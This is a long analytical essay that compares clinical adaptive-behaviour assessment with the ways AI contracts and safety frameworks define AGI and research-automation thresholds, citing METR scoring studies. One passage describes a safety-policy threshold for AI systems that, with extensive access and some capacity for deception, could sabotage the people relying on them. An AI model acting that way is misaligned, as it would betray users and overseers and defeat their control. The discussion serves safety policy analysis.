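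Daniel, a hypothetical 30-year-old, learned to cook at college and lives with his mother. He can make a decent stew but never does, because she makes dinner. If cooking were part of an IQ test, the examiner would give him a kitchen and a recipe, and he would get full marks. On the Vineland he gets zero for cooking. Under Pearson's rules, a person also gets zero if they never learned to cook, physically can't, prefer not to, or have a family that won't allow it.

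Daniel scores a little differently on the other scales. The ABAS-3 reserves zero for people who are unable to do something, so he gets 1 out of 3. On the DABS he gets zero if he never cooks, or 1 if he cooks when his mother tells him to. Tassé and colleagues label the zero rating "no ability", but Daniel is able to cook. Some items also measure ability directly, such as the DABS item about banknotes. Adaptive scales therefore measure mostly typical performance and some best performance.

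Suppose Marta's sister, out of loyalty, counts the six things Marta sometimes does as things she usually does, because Marta is able to do them. The household raw score rises from 24 to 30, the score for that part of the domain from 9 to 13, and the domain score from 70 to 78. Marta is now above the usual cutoff, though nothing in her life has changed. Pearson tells clinicians to explain to informants that the form concerns typical performance, which suggests that confusing it with ability is a common mistake.

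A low score for typical performance doesn't show what a person would do in different circumstances. If Daniel's mother moved out, he might start cooking the next day, or he might eat only toast. The Vineland can't distinguish these outcomes, and a cooking test could only show that he can make the stew. The same uncertainty applies to an AI model that nobody has used for a particular job, because it has no typical performance at that job to report.

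### How well IQ predicts everyday functioning

The largest body of evidence comes from *The Relation between Intelligence and Adaptive Behavior* (Alexander, 2017), a doctoral thesis that combined 148 samples totalling 16,468 people. The underlying studies and test manuals date from 1937 to 2017, and their correlations between IQ and adaptive behaviour ranged from −0.15 to 0.95. The average, weighted towards larger samples, was 0.46. Random error in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, and an unusually wide or narrow range of IQs in a sample also changes it. After correcting for both, Alexander estimated the correlation at 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.55), which means the two scores share about 26% of their variation. Alexander and Reynolds later published the same estimate in a journal article.

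The single figure conceals a lot of variety. Error and differences in range accounted for only 45% of the spread between studies, so the relation itself probably differs from group to group. Alexander found that it tended to weaken as IQ rose:

| Average IQ of the sample | Corrected correlation with adaptive score |
|---|---|
| 39 and below | 0.54 |
| 40–49 | 0.75 |
| 50–59 | 0.61 |
| 60–69 | 0.51 |
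| 70–79 | 0.47 |
| 80–89 | 0.56 |
| 90–99 | 0.45 |
| 100–109 | 0.35 |
| 110 and above | 0.41 |

Alexander also looked at individual scores from 139 people who had taken a recent Wechsler test. Everyday functioning rose with IQ between about 50 and 100 and then levelled off. The group was small, and the table above shows some relation among people with high IQs, so the levelling off may not hold generally. If it does, IQ scores are least useful as a guide to everyday functioning at the upper end, which is the range that matters for an AGI clause.

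The correlation was also lower when parents or caregivers reported on the person (0.49) than when assessors tested everyday skills directly (0.60). Only five samples used direct testing and the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. But one would expect such a difference if a direct test of practical skills is another measure of best performance.

A correlation between IQ and adaptive behaviour scores doesn't show how far apart the two scores are, but research on autistic people does. *The misnomer of 'high functioning autism'* (2019), by Alvares and colleagues, examined 2,225 autistic children and adolescents in Western Australia, of whom 1,041 had an intellectual disability and 1,184 did not. Vineland scores were close to IQ in those with an intellectual disability. They were significantly lower than IQ in those without one, and the gap was still large among children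 diagnosed at older ages. The researchers recommended dropping the term "high functioning autism" when it is based only on an IQ score.

Grouping the children this way partly explains the match in those with intellectual disability, since the diagnosis requires both IQ and adaptive scores to be low, but it doesn't explain the gap in the others. In the general population, people with an average IQ also have average adaptive scores as a group, however weak the correlation. Alexander's corrected correlation for autistic samples was 0.54, about the same as for everyone. So IQ can rank autistic people's everyday functioning about as well as other people's, while still overestimating its level in many of them. Benchmarks could likewise rank AI models in the right order for real work and still greatly overstate how much of it any of them can do.

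Alvares overstated the conclusion in a University of Western Australia press release, saying "How well you function is not about your IQ". A correlation of about 0.5 is substantial in psychology. *Investigating the factors underlying adaptive functioning in autism*, a European study, reports more carefully that autistic people with higher intellectual functioning typically manage better, but less well than their general ability would suggest.

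### One person near the cutoff

A correlation of 0.5 is useful for groups and quite poor for individuals. Take someone with an IQ of exactly 70. The best prediction of their adaptive score is

100 + 0.51 × (70 − 100) ≈ 85,

which is only one standard deviation below the mean. By Alexander's calculation, IQ would have to fall to 41 before the predicted adaptive score reached 70.

The prediction also has a wide margin. If both scores follow the normal curve, individual results scatter around it with a standard deviation of

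15 × √(1 − 0.51²) ≈ 13.

About 95% of people with an IQ of 70 would therefore have adaptive scores between 59 and 110, from serious difficulty to better than average. Roughly one in eight would score 70 or below. That chance is about 14% at an IQ of 69 and 12% at 71, so people just below and just above the IQ cutoff have almost the same prospects in everyday life.

People with low IQs are still more likely than others to have low adaptive scores. Alexander reports that about 17% of people with IQs of 70 or below would also have overall adaptive scores of 70 or below, compared with 2.3% of the whole population. A clinician who knows only that someone's IQ is low therefore has good reason to assess how they manage, but shouldn't assume the result.

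### How adaptive criteria change who qualifies

If clinicians required both IQ and adaptive behaviour scores to be 70 or below, about 0.4% of people would qualify, according to Alexander's figures for a correlation of 0.5 between the two. Raising the adaptive cutoff to about 78 would double the share to 0.8%. In the United States, which Alexander assumed has 325 million people, the number who qualify would rise from 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Researchers usually report a prevalence of about 1%, more than twice what the strict cutoffs would produce, so clinicians are probably applying a looser standard.

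One reason is that they don't have to use the overall score. Platt, Keyes and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual disability and mental disorders in a US population representative sample*, counted a low score in any one area as an adaptive deficit, and set the cutoff at 76 for both IQ and adaptive behaviour. Of 6,256 American adolescents, 3.2% met both conditions. On a normal curve, about 5.5% of people score 76 or below, which suggests that more than half of those with low IQs also had an adaptive deficit. Platt and colleagues had to build their adaptive measure from 44 questions in an existing survey, so it is rougher than a Vineland. Even so, the gap between 0.4% and 3.2% comes mostly from where the researchers set the cutoffs and how they combined the scores.

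The change to DSM-5 in 2013 had a smaller effect. The earlier edition required deficits in two of a longer list of narrow skill areas, while DSM-5 required a deficit in any one of the three broad domains. Behaviorist Book Club's *To ID or not to ID?*, a summary for practitioners, reports that Papazoglou and colleagues (2014) found about 9% fewer diagnoses under the new rule. The new rule can be stricter because a person can fail at a couple of narrow skills and still do well enough across a broad domain.

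There is less evidence on severity grades. Lambregts-Rommelse and colleagues noted in 2023 that little was known about the consequences of the switch. *Cognitive, adaptive and daily life functioning in adults with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome* covers adults with a genetic condition caused by a missing piece of chromosome 22. Its researchers would class someone with an IQ of 74 who needed daily help with washing and meals as having a mild intellectual disability, even though a strict IQ limit of 70 would rule that out. For most participants, however, IQ alone gave the same grade as the full clinical assessment. Some agreement was inevitable because the assessing clinicians knew the IQ scores, but the switch may have made little difference to most people in this group.

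Adaptive scales do not fully solve the problem that IQ tests have at the bottom of the range. *Reliability and Validity of the Diagnostic Instrument on Adaptive Behaviour* notes that differences in adaptive behaviour can also be hard to measure in people with severe or profound disabilities, which is why its researchers developed a separate instrument for them.

### Culture and opportunity

Critics can fairly object that adaptive behaviour is a loose idea, and that a score for it partly measures a person's surroundings. A copy of the DSM-5 entry from the UNC School of Government lists education, motivation, job opportunities and cultural experience among the influences on adaptive functioning. Under Pearson's scoring rules, a teenager whose parents won't let her go out alone gets zero for going out alone. *Intelligence profiles and adaptive behaviors of high-functioning autism spectrum disorder*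 named overprotective parents and grandparents, and lack of daily practice, as things that hold back children's adaptive behaviour in China.

Moving to a new home can raise a person's score. Charlie Lakin and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of people who left institutions for less restrictive homes in the community, and a chapter on adaptive behaviour in the *Handbook of Positive Psychology* reports that all but three found improvements. The gains were largest in self-care, household tasks and social skills. Some of these people must have learned new things, but others may have scored higher only because they had a kitchen for the first time.

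The scales also differ in how closely their scores follow IQ. In Alexander's analysis, the corrected correlation was 0.25 for one older scale and 0.75 for another. The samples differed as well as the questions, but the two scales probably didn't measure quite the same thing. Kaufmann, who worked on the DSM-5 criteria, wrote in *Intellectual disability's introduction in the DSM-5* that evidence for their reliability and validity was still lacking.

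Defenders reply that the better scales are sound. Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2015), in *A Systematic Review and Psychometric Evaluation of Adaptive Behavior Scales*, reviewed the test manuals and concluded that school psychologists have several evidence-based scales to choose from. When two interviewers assessed the same people on the Vineland-3, their overall scores had a correlation of 0.79, which is good but leaves enough disagreement to matter near a cutoff. Alexander found no clear difference in the correlation with IQ between the main modern scales, or between mainly Black and mainly white samples. The similarity between samples is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because the correlation within a community would stay the same even if a scale took ten points off everyone in it.

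They also argue that the measure should include a person's surroundings. AAIDD tells assessors to consider the community typical of the person's peers, and differences in language and culture. Adaptive behaviour means meeting the demands of a particular place and time, so the questions have to change when those demands do, for instance when people start banking by phone. On this view, the scales worked correctly when they recorded gains in people who had left institutions, because those people really were doing more for themselves.

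This is a good reply when the purpose is to arrange support, which depends on where someone lives and who is around to help. It is less convincing when a legal right depends on one yes-or-no answer, because a change of address could then change the answer without any change in ability. An AI trigger would be more exposed to this problem than a diagnosis, because a developer decides which jobs its model may do and could limit the model's record of work by giving it few jobs.

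## How AGI and capability thresholds have been defined

AI contracts and safety policies have no standard kind of evidence for AGI. Some define it by test scores, some by money, some by the judgment of an expert panel, and some by whether AI could do the work of a particular group of people. Any of these definitions can look sensible until a system appears that meets it without having what the drafters cared about, or the reverse.

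### Test scores

*A Definition of AGI* sets the threshold for AGI at the abilities of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors based their definition on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and divides those into narrower ones. Most modern intelligence tests follow the theory to some degree. They adapted it into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

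| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
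| Long-term memory storage | learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 57% in total, 30 points more than GPT-4. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, and both models scored zero for storing new memories. The total is easy to misread as the share of a job that GPT-5 could do, but an employee who forgot the whole of the previous day every morning could not do 57% of a job.

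The researchers tested narrow abilities directly because a system can often complete a broad task using what they call compensatory strategies. For example, a model with no lasting memory might be able to run a month-long project if its software pasted the project's whole history into every request. The finished project would not show that the model lacked lasting memory.

Someone assessing adaptive functioning would usually want to know whether a workaround works. A man with a poor memory who writes every appointment in a diary, and turns up to all of them, has a deficit on a memory test but none in keeping appointments. A customer who wants a project finished would likewise care whether an AI system's workarounds get it done. The battery is better for measuring how closely a system's mind resembles a human one, which is a reasonable scientific question but not the concern of most contracts.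 The paper that proposes the battery describes its target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and doesn't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

One objection is that many educated adults would not score 100 either. A deaf professor would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Similarly, an AI system that did every office job well but couldn't keep a beat would not qualify as AGI under the battery, even though that skill wouldn't matter to employers.

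It could also be hard to use in a dispute. The paper describes the tasks but doesn't fix the questions, so assessors can score a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but the two parties to a contract could each assess the system honestly and reach different totals.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems by percentile against skilled adults. A system is "competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th, with separate ratings for narrow and general systems. Unlike a raw benchmark percentage, these grades compare systems with people. The researchers left the choice of tests to later work, but wanted them to consist of tasks that people value in real life. They also argued that a definition of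 AGI should depend on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it, because law and public opinion can keep a capable system out of use. This is an objection to making AGI triggers depend on a record of work.

### Work and profit

OpenAI's charter, first published in April 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", where "most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages. Suppose a system does all desk work better than people but no physical work. If desk work takes up 45% of working hours and earns 60% of wages, the system counts as AGI when "most" is measured by wages but not when it is measured by hours.

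A less obvious problem is that what counts as "economically valuable" can change as AI improves. When machines do something very cheaply, its price falls, and so may its share of the economy. If AI took over translation and then bookkeeping, people would soon pay very little for either, and most of the work that still paid well would be work AI couldn't do. A system could take over one occupation after another without ever meeting the definition. A definition could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their pay at a past date, but the charter's doesn't.

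Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the history of a contract that depended on the term "AGI". In December 2024, the technology news outlet The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft had made the year before. The agreement said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

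A company could make $100 billion in total profit without anything like AGI. If 500 million people paid $20 a month for a chatbot, its owner would take in $120 billion a year. At a 10% profit margin, the owner would pass $100 billion in profit after a little over eight years, even if the chatbot never improved.

AGI could also arrive without the profit. Suppose OpenAI built a system that could do any job, and two rivals released equivalents a few months later. Competition might push the price down to roughly the cost of running the system, so customers would get nearly all the benefit. OpenAI would also earn little if it gave the system away or kept it off the market because it was dangerous.

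The phrase "ability to generate" partly fixes this, because a system might have the ability even if OpenAI never collected the money. But then somebody has to forecast the profits, and accountants can no longer check whether the definition has been met, which was its one real advantage. The definition makes more sense as a way to protect investors, who wanted their returns before a declaration of AGI could cut them off, than as a description of any technology.

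### The expert panel and what replaced it

From 2019 Microsoft had licensed what OpenAI called its "pre-AGI technologies", and Willison describes a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to announce AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it. In October 2025 they agreed on a referee. OpenAI (2025) announced that once it declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the answer:

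- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- The two companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI.

Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, whatever the panel decided. The companies had therefore already limited what they could gain or lose from the panel's decision.

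The announcement did not give the panel's members or the criteria they would apply. The companies said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed, so one existed, but they did not publish it. Without a clear criterion, experts can reasonably disagree. GPT-6 Astra came out after the clause was removed, but two competent panels could have reached opposite verdicts on it, because it did far better at mathematics than at office-type tasks. Clinicians also rely on judgement, but they have norms and a cutoff to refer to.

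The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. This protected Microsoft against the risk it faced, a premature claim. The same arrangement would not work in a safety framework, where a developer might stay silent because a declaration would oblige it to adopt expensive safeguards.

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The new terms depended on two dates and a cap, so no panel had to make a judgement about AI. Willison and The Verge both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was dead. Siegler quotes Brockman saying in September that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger, which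 supports that reading.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may or may not contain a trigger of this kind. According to GeekWire, Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion, of which $35 billion would come later. Amazon can pay the $35 billion at any time, but must pay it if OpenAI files to go public, or within five business days of a "Mandatory Funding Event". The public version of the filing leaves out the definition of that event. If neither event has happened by the end of 2028, Amazon no longer has to pay.

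The Verge and others speculated that the missing milestone was AGI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone was something else, and it may well be. But Altman's sentence, taken literally, doesn't rule out AGI, because reaching the milestone would oblige Amazon to pay, not end the deal. Outsiders will at least be able to tell whether OpenAI has gone public.

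### Replacing researchers or speeding up research

Safety frameworks mostly avoid the term AGI. The thresholds closest to it concern AI that does AI research, since such a system could speed up every other dangerous capability's development. Anthropic has rewritten its version of this threshold several times. Anthropic (2026) gives the dates of the changes, and Williams and Freund compare the older wordings in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

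| Date | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025, lower level | fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic |
| March 2025, higher level | cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| February 2026 | compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | the same, with a note that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
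| July 2026 | replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress |

Anthropic's test for replacing people became far more demanding, changing from whether AI could replace one junior researcher to whether it could replace the whole research staff. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached the entry-level threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also dropped the accompanying promise to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

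A more charitable explanation is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it had crossed a high threshold, since crossing one could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. On balance, they preferred honesty about what a company will do to a promise it won't keep, though they also complained that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". Any trigger that depends on what a developer reports has this problem, however good the measure.

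Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) has the most detailed wording so far. Its replacement criterion is whether models "would be able to" substitute for Anthropic's staff at "competitive cost". The criterion is hypothetical because Anthropic is unlikely to remove its staff to test it. "Competitive cost" means within a factor of five, so if a researcher cost $500,000 a year, AI that did the same job for $2.5 million would still count.

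The acceleration test is more complicated. Anthropic measures progress partly by "effective scaleup", which combines the growth in computing power with improvements in how efficiently programs use it. In its example, both improve threefold in a normal year, which gives

3 × 3 = 9.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81.

A doubled rate is therefore an 81-fold improvement in a year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling the rate also takes more than doubling researchers' output. If researchers have twice as many ideas but no more computers to test them on, progress may speed up only a little.

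The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects this doubling against two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened, because two years at threefold also make ninefold. But progress is no faster than it used to be, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic added a note on this kind of case in July. It wants to detect the start of AI improving itself faster and faster, and in such a case the trend might stay level. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

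It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. This requirement resembles the sentence that psychiatrists removed from DSM-5 in 2022, which required adaptive deficits to be "directly related" to intellectual ones. Causes are probably just as hard to separate inside an AI company, which usually hires people, buys computers and improves its models at the same time. Anthropic requires plausibility instead of proof, which seems a sensible way to consider causes without blocking every finding.

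A system can pass one test and fail the other. An AI that did 95% of Anthropic's research work almost instantly, but left the remaining 5% to people, would fail the replacement test because the company would still need staff. If human labour had been the only thing holding research back, though, the work would now take a twentieth of the time, which would easily pass the acceleration test. An AI that did everything the staff do, at the same speed and four times the cost, would pass the replacement test without making progress any faster.

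Version 3.4 seems to have remained in force into the autumn. On 12 November, Zinner (2026) still quoted its wording in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reporting that Anthropic had judged the threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

### How other developers word it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. For example, an improvement as large as the one between two earlier OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would have to take about four weeks.

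The High level describes an effect on ordinary work, which makes it fairly close to an adaptive criterion, but it would still be hard to apply. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI said in September that its AI agents did three days' work for every one its human researchers did. On a simple count of days, this would be like giving each researcher three assistants, which seems to be more than High requires. But an agent's day of work might consist of reruns and minor fixes, in which case three such days might be worth less than one day from a good engineer.

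*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the Critical level's superhuman agent is undefined and in any case comes too late to be useful. The speed test also comes late, because six months at five times the 2024 pace equals two and a half years of progress, which the critique rounds up to three. The framework doesn't define "generation" or "several months". Outside organisations assessed GPT-5.5's biological and cyber risks, but no one outside OpenAI evaluated it for self-improvement.

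These points are mostly strong, but the critique is less fair when it contrasts OpenAI's fivefold test with Anthropic's twofold one. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. At its own threshold, Anthropic mainly plans security projects, closer monitoring, tests of its models' behaviour and published reports. Anthropic promises to delay development only in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. A company can more easily accept a low threshold when crossing it requires less of it. OpenAI's commitment is also conditional, since the framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection.

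The critique instead proposes halting development when a model's time horizon, as measured by an independent body, reaches two months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. This threshold is much easier to check than a "superhuman research-scientist agent". But it is again a test score, and it would be a good trigger only if success on the test tasks carried over to research.

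The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* combined acceleration and replacement, much as Anthropic now does. One level was AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. Another was AI that could do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. All three companies have at some point used both the pace of progress and the replacement of researchers, though with different numbers.

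OpenAI's levels may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the framework in August 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed building an automated AI researcher as part of the first of its three main goals, so the company is trying to create something close to what its own framework treats as a danger sign. A later OpenAI proposal would bring back test scores as part of the assessment. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is far removed from everyday work, but unlike a record of work, it can be calculated before anyone has used the model.

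### Which definitions resemble adaptive criteria

An adaptive assessment combines typical performance with a suitable comparison group. Few of the AI definitions have both.

| Definition | What counts as evidence | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | test scores | a well-educated adult |
| OpenAI's charter | performance at work | humans, across most valuable work |
| 2023 profit definition | ability to earn | a sum of money |
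| Anthropic, replacement | what AI could do if asked | its own research staff |
| Anthropic, acceleration | results, observed or expected | the pace of progress without much help from AI |
| OpenAI, High | effect on researchers' work | OpenAI researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | a superhuman agent, or results over several months | AI progress in 2024 |

OpenAI's two levels and Anthropic's acceleration test come closest to adaptive assessment, because they can depend on results from real research. The speed test in OpenAI's Critical level also requires the results to last, as the trial version of the Vineland does when it rates only people who have held a job for at least three months. But the two acceleration tests measure the output of a whole company, including its people and computers, so they don't show what any one model contributed. An adaptive scale would divide the work into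 parts, such as planning experiments and noticing errors, and measure how often the model did each without help.

Another threshold in Anthropic's policy, which concerns AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them and not AGI, is more like the clinical diagnosis. A system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate capacity for acting on its own and for deception, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe much more likely. The threshold therefore depends on both what the system can do and how people use it, much as a diagnosis of intellectual disability requires both a low IQ and poor everyday functioning. The policy lists it in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". If a company removed a model's access to the company's servers, the model might no longer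 meet the threshold, even though the model itself had not changed.

### Should a trigger track what a system does?

The proposal's first premise is that a trigger should depend on what a system does in the world. Morris and colleagues gave the best reason to doubt this when they argued for assessing a system's potential rather than its deployment. If the law bans AI doctors, AI will have no record of treating patients, however well it could treat them. How much this objection matters depends on what the trigger is for.

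When a trigger divides money and rights, the premise is mostly right, because the parties care about what the technology is worth to them, and a ban on AI doctors makes it worth less for now. Still, the owner's profit is a poor substitute for evidence about the work a system does. The parties don't always need such evidence. Microsoft and OpenAI settled on dates and a cap, which gave both sides certainty, though the payments no longer depend on how the technology turns out. Gathering a record of a system's work seems worthwhile only where one side won't accept a date.

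For safeguards, the premise is right about only some dangers. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The first time a model gave that help in the world could be the catastrophe itself, so the threshold has to depend on ability. A legal ban on such use would not remove the danger, because a terrorist who stole the model would ignore it. For sabotage, it makes sense to count what people let a system do, since a model with no access to anything important has little chance to cause harm. Automated research is in between. The danger comes from research actually accelerating, but a company that waits to see the full effect may have no time left to prepare. Anthropic's phrase "observe or expect" allows for this, because a forecast can meet the threshold before the effect has been observed.

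The premise is easiest to accept for public declarations. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at Astra's launch, but most people who hear that AGI has arrived will take this to be about what computers can now do for them. Siegler objected that AGI was supposedly here, yet a computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

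## AI test scores compared with sustained real-world work

The proposal depends on there being a meaningful difference between test scores and everyday performance. When a model does well on a mathematics test and badly at office work, the two assessments usually differ in both the kind of work and the scoring method, so it is hard to know which caused the gap. The clearest evidence comes from studies that keep the model and the task the same and change only the scoring.

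### The same code, scored twice

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI systems, published a study of this kind in March. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In a real project, a maintainer, who helps look after the code, would decide whether to merge the change. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. The automatic tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes came from AI.

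The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and that the projects had merged at the time. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewers. Suppose a model's code passes the tests on 50 problems out of 100, and maintainers would merge 17 of those changes. The adjusted rate is

17 / 0.68 = 25%,

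which is half the test score. The actual results were similar. On average the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that passed. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points.

The acceptance rate for human code affects every result but is based on only 47 changes. With the usual margin of error, it could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. At those limits, the adjusted rate in the example would be 31% and 21%, both still well below 50%. The gap also appeared in all three projects, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

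Some of the rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar test scores, passing the tests on 61 and 63 of the 95 problems, but the maintainers' reviews showed that GPT-5's code was of substantially lower quality.

The study probably overstates the gap in ordinary use, because the models had only one attempt, while a junior programmer would usually revise the work after getting comments and resubmit it. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems and says the results don't show a basic limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025.

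Automatic tests can also fail code that maintainers would accept. OpenAI has warned that tests in coding benchmarks can be too strict because their writers had one particular solution in mind. METR checked 27 problems where a model's code had failed the tests and found one where the maintainers would have accepted the code. Such errors seem too rare to offset the cases where tests pass code that maintainers would reject.

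The gap may be wider on larger tasks. Human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average in this study and more than 500 in a smaller METR study from 2025. In the smaller study, one model attempted 18 tasks and passed the automatic tests on about 38% of them, but METR's staff judged none of its code ready to merge. The studies differ in other ways, including who reviewed the code, so the comparison is only suggestive.

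METR has since used human judges for work that automatic tests can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar was therefore presumably lower than real usefulness.

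### Right once and right every time

Adaptive scales measure what a person usually does. A benchmark score is often an average over single attempts, which doesn't show whether a model would succeed again on a similar question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested for this consistency with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four, an original and three close variants.

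The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which required four correct answers out of four within a family. The best result on that score was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of four correct answers in a row is

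0.97⁴ ≈ 89%.

If mistakes were scattered, 96% accuracy would produce a stricter score of 85%, and 98% accuracy would produce 92%. The actual stricter scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, at or somewhat below what scattered mistakes would produce. If all the errors had come from a few difficult families, the stricter score would have stayed close to 97%. Scattered errors are worse for an employer because they make it hard to know which answers need checking.

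The same arithmetic matters more in a long job. A job of 50 steps, each with a 97% chance of success, would go perfectly only 22% of the time. The success rate in real work can be higher, because a worker who notices a mistake can go back and correct it.

Kelly and colleagues selected prompts partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so the results probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that uses a model only for text would see fewer mistakes. Because the exam is a test rather than sustained work, it shows only that single-try scores overstate how consistently a model performs.

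### How a time horizon is estimated

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is probably the most widely quoted attempt to express AI ability in terms of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and computers can score them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. Their length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, its length is two hours, the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4.

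The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For an invented model, the curve might be

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4.2 − 0.6 × log₂ t))),

where t is the human time in minutes. It gives these chances:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
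| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |

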